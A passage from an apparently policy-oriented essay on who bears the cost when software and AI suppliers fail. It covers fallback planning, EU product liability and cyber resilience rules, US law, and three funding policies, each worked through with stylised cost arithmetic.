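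| Matters little | Tier 3: a tool that reads an obsolete file format | Tier 4: a tool that drafts meeting notes |

Firms would then set limits on wrong answers as well as downtime, rehearse their fallbacks and add up everything that depends on each provider. Shelby argues that a fallback "documented but not resourced is not a control". If a bank dismisses its call centre staff, the assistant moves from tier 2 to tier 1, regardless of what the bank has documented.

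Paying for a fallback can cancel the saving that made AI attractive. The monitoring firm in the earlier example received 200 alerts an hour, and each analyst could check 15. Checking them all by hand would take 14 analysts on duty instead of two. Each post takes five people to staff, so the firm would need 60 more analysts, at £3 million a year. Keeping a second developer's model as the fallback, and testing the switch to it, would cost far less.

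Shelby uses argument and stylised examples, which don't show how many firms have this gap. The proposals also put the work on customers, who can't see how many others rely on the same model. Shelby accepts that only regulators could measure this, and that a firm would struggle to detect a decline in a model it can reach only through the supplier's interface.

### Software makers' duties in the EU

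The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats AI systems and other software as products, whether they run on the customer's computer or in the cloud. An injured person must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can presume some of these elements when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A maker cannot exclude this liability by contract, and a hacker's part in the harm does not reduce it.

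Businesses can't claim under the directive, which covers people's injuries, damage to their property and the loss of data they don't use for work. It excludes companies' lost income and property used only for work, and it doesn't apply to software that volunteers give away outside any business. If faulty security software crashed a Lyon hospital's computers and a patient died because treatment came late, the family could sue the software's maker, though it might be hard to prove that the crash caused the death. The hospital would have to rely on its contract to recover its own losses. The directive does not bind Britain, so it would not help the clinic's patients.

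The Cyber Resilience Act sets duties that apply before anyone is harmed. Its timetable required makers of connected products to begin reporting actively exploited flaws on 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to supply free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Updates must install automatically where that suits the product, unless the user opts out or postpones them. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

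The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the law that applies to security companies. It classes antivirus and endpoint products as "important", and firewalls need an outside assessment before they go on sale. But it generally doesn't cover AI models that customers only use online, or medical devices, which have their own rules. A British clinic would probably receive the same browser updates as one in Dublin, since a maker has little reason to write two versions, but the Act wouldn't improve an old ultrasound machine in either clinic.

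Automatic updates could also deliver a faulty change to everyone quickly. The Act does not stop makers from releasing updates in stages, and its requirement to fix flaws "without delay" leaves room for an hour's pause like the one that limited losses in the earlier example. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported that European authorities were being urged to act on poor patching by large technology companies.

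### The United States

American law leaves more of the loss with customers. In most states, a company that has suffered only financial loss generally can't sue its supplier for ordinary negligence and has to rely on their contract. Federal banking regulators can examine companies that perform services for banks, but regulators have no similar power over companies that serve clinics or airlines.

The Biden administration's 2023 cyber security strategy proposed legislation that would have stopped software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, and given legal protection to those that followed secure development practices. Congress did not pass it before the administration ended. In June 2025 President Trump cancelled a related plan to make companies selling software to the government submit proof of secure development. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin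 and Josh Hawley introduced that September, would let people harmed by AI systems sue their developers under federal product liability law.

Voluntary promises have covered some of what regulators require. In May 2024, 68 companies signed CISA's pledge to make measurable progress within a year on seven goals, such as wider use of a second login check and faster patching by customers. None of the goals concerned testing updates on a small group first, and CrowdStrike's crash came two months later. The pledge was also not legally binding, so customers could not have claimed anything from a company that broke it.

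Holding software makers liable would miss one large source of American risk, the ageing computer systems that businesses still run. Geller (2026), in *'What the hell is going on?'*, expected businesses to struggle to upgrade these systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws. If an airport runs software long after its maker stopped supporting it, a court might reasonably blame the airport.

### Three policies and who pays for them

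Governments could go beyond these laws by making providers liable for business losses, funding a security service for small organisations, or requiring customers to rely on more than one provider.

| Policy | Who pays at first | Who pays in the end | What the physiotherapists get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability on providers | Providers and their insurers | Customers, through prices, and shareholders | Safer software, if they use it |
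| Tax-funded service | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | Monitoring and help |
| Mandatory diversification | Customers | Customers and the people they serve | Little, unless other clinics stay open |

Liability makes the company that can prevent a failure pay for it. Critics object that it entrenches large providers, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If documents, audits and lawyers cost £2 million a year, a provider with 10,000 customers would need £200 from each, while a rival with 200 customers would need £10,000 from each and would probably close or sell itself to the larger company. Paying for losses doesn't have this effect by itself, since a provider with a tenth of the customers has roughly a tenth of the losses to cover.

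The EU has tried to limit the fixed costs for small companies. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts them from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, and the Product Liability Directive lets a manufacturer that uses a small company's software agree not to seek reimbursement from that company for claims. Designation goes further by putting the heaviest duties only on the largest providers. In the EU, those providers also pay fees towards their own oversight. British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover their oversight costs (Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026)).

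Suppliers can volunteer for designation under DORA, and Simmons & Simmons' *DORA* advised that doing so could give them a competitive edge. Cautious banks might then prefer designated suppliers, leaving smaller ones with less business. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) addressed part of this risk by stressing that designation is not authorisation.

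Of these policies, only a tax-funded service is designed for organisations without a provider. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already sends free warnings to organisations that register, and CISA scans American utilities' internet connections at no charge, but neither monitors a physiotherapy practice's computers overnight. Covering 100,000 small organisations would cost £50 million a year, at the £500 each that shared monitoring cost in the earlier example. If a major attack costs a clinic £500,000 and outsiders £1.5 million, the service would pay for itself by cutting each clinic's yearly chance of such an attack by 0.025 percentage points.

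The government could create a new single point of failure. The cheapest bid might well come from a company that already dominates the market, and a bad update could then stop 100,000 organisations that had never shared a system before, including the physiotherapists, who escaped the CrowdStrike crash. Splitting the work among ten operators that use different products would reduce this danger at little cost, since at the £500 price each team of five analysts needs only about 500 customers.

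Mandatory diversification addresses joint failures directly, but it is easy to do badly. Requiring every organisation to buy from two providers would make the clinic spend £12,000 a year to prevent £810 of losses. Capping each provider's market share, as Geer and his colleagues proposed in 2003, avoids paying twice but pushes some customers to a second-best product. Suppose the cap moves half of the 1,000 organisations in the example to a provider that fails in 1% of years instead of 0.5%. Average failures would rise from 5 to 7.5 a year, but each joint failure would hit only half as many organisations. Under the earlier formula, if a failure hitting all 1,000 triples each victim's loss to 3L, one hitting 500 doubles it to 2L. Expected losses would then be 15L a year with or without the cap (5 × 3L or 7.5 × 2L), so the cap would reduce total losses only if a complete failure more than tripled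 each victim's loss.

Governments can instead make it easier to leave a provider. In October the EU was planning to designate AWS and Microsoft's Azure as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on dominant platforms (Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*). Regulators could also require providers to diversify their own systems. Form3, one of the UK's nine critical third parties, runs its payment service on several companies' clouds at once. If a provider with 1,000 customers spent £1 million a year to do the same, each customer would pay £1,000 a year for protection against a cloud failure, and none would have to learn a second system.
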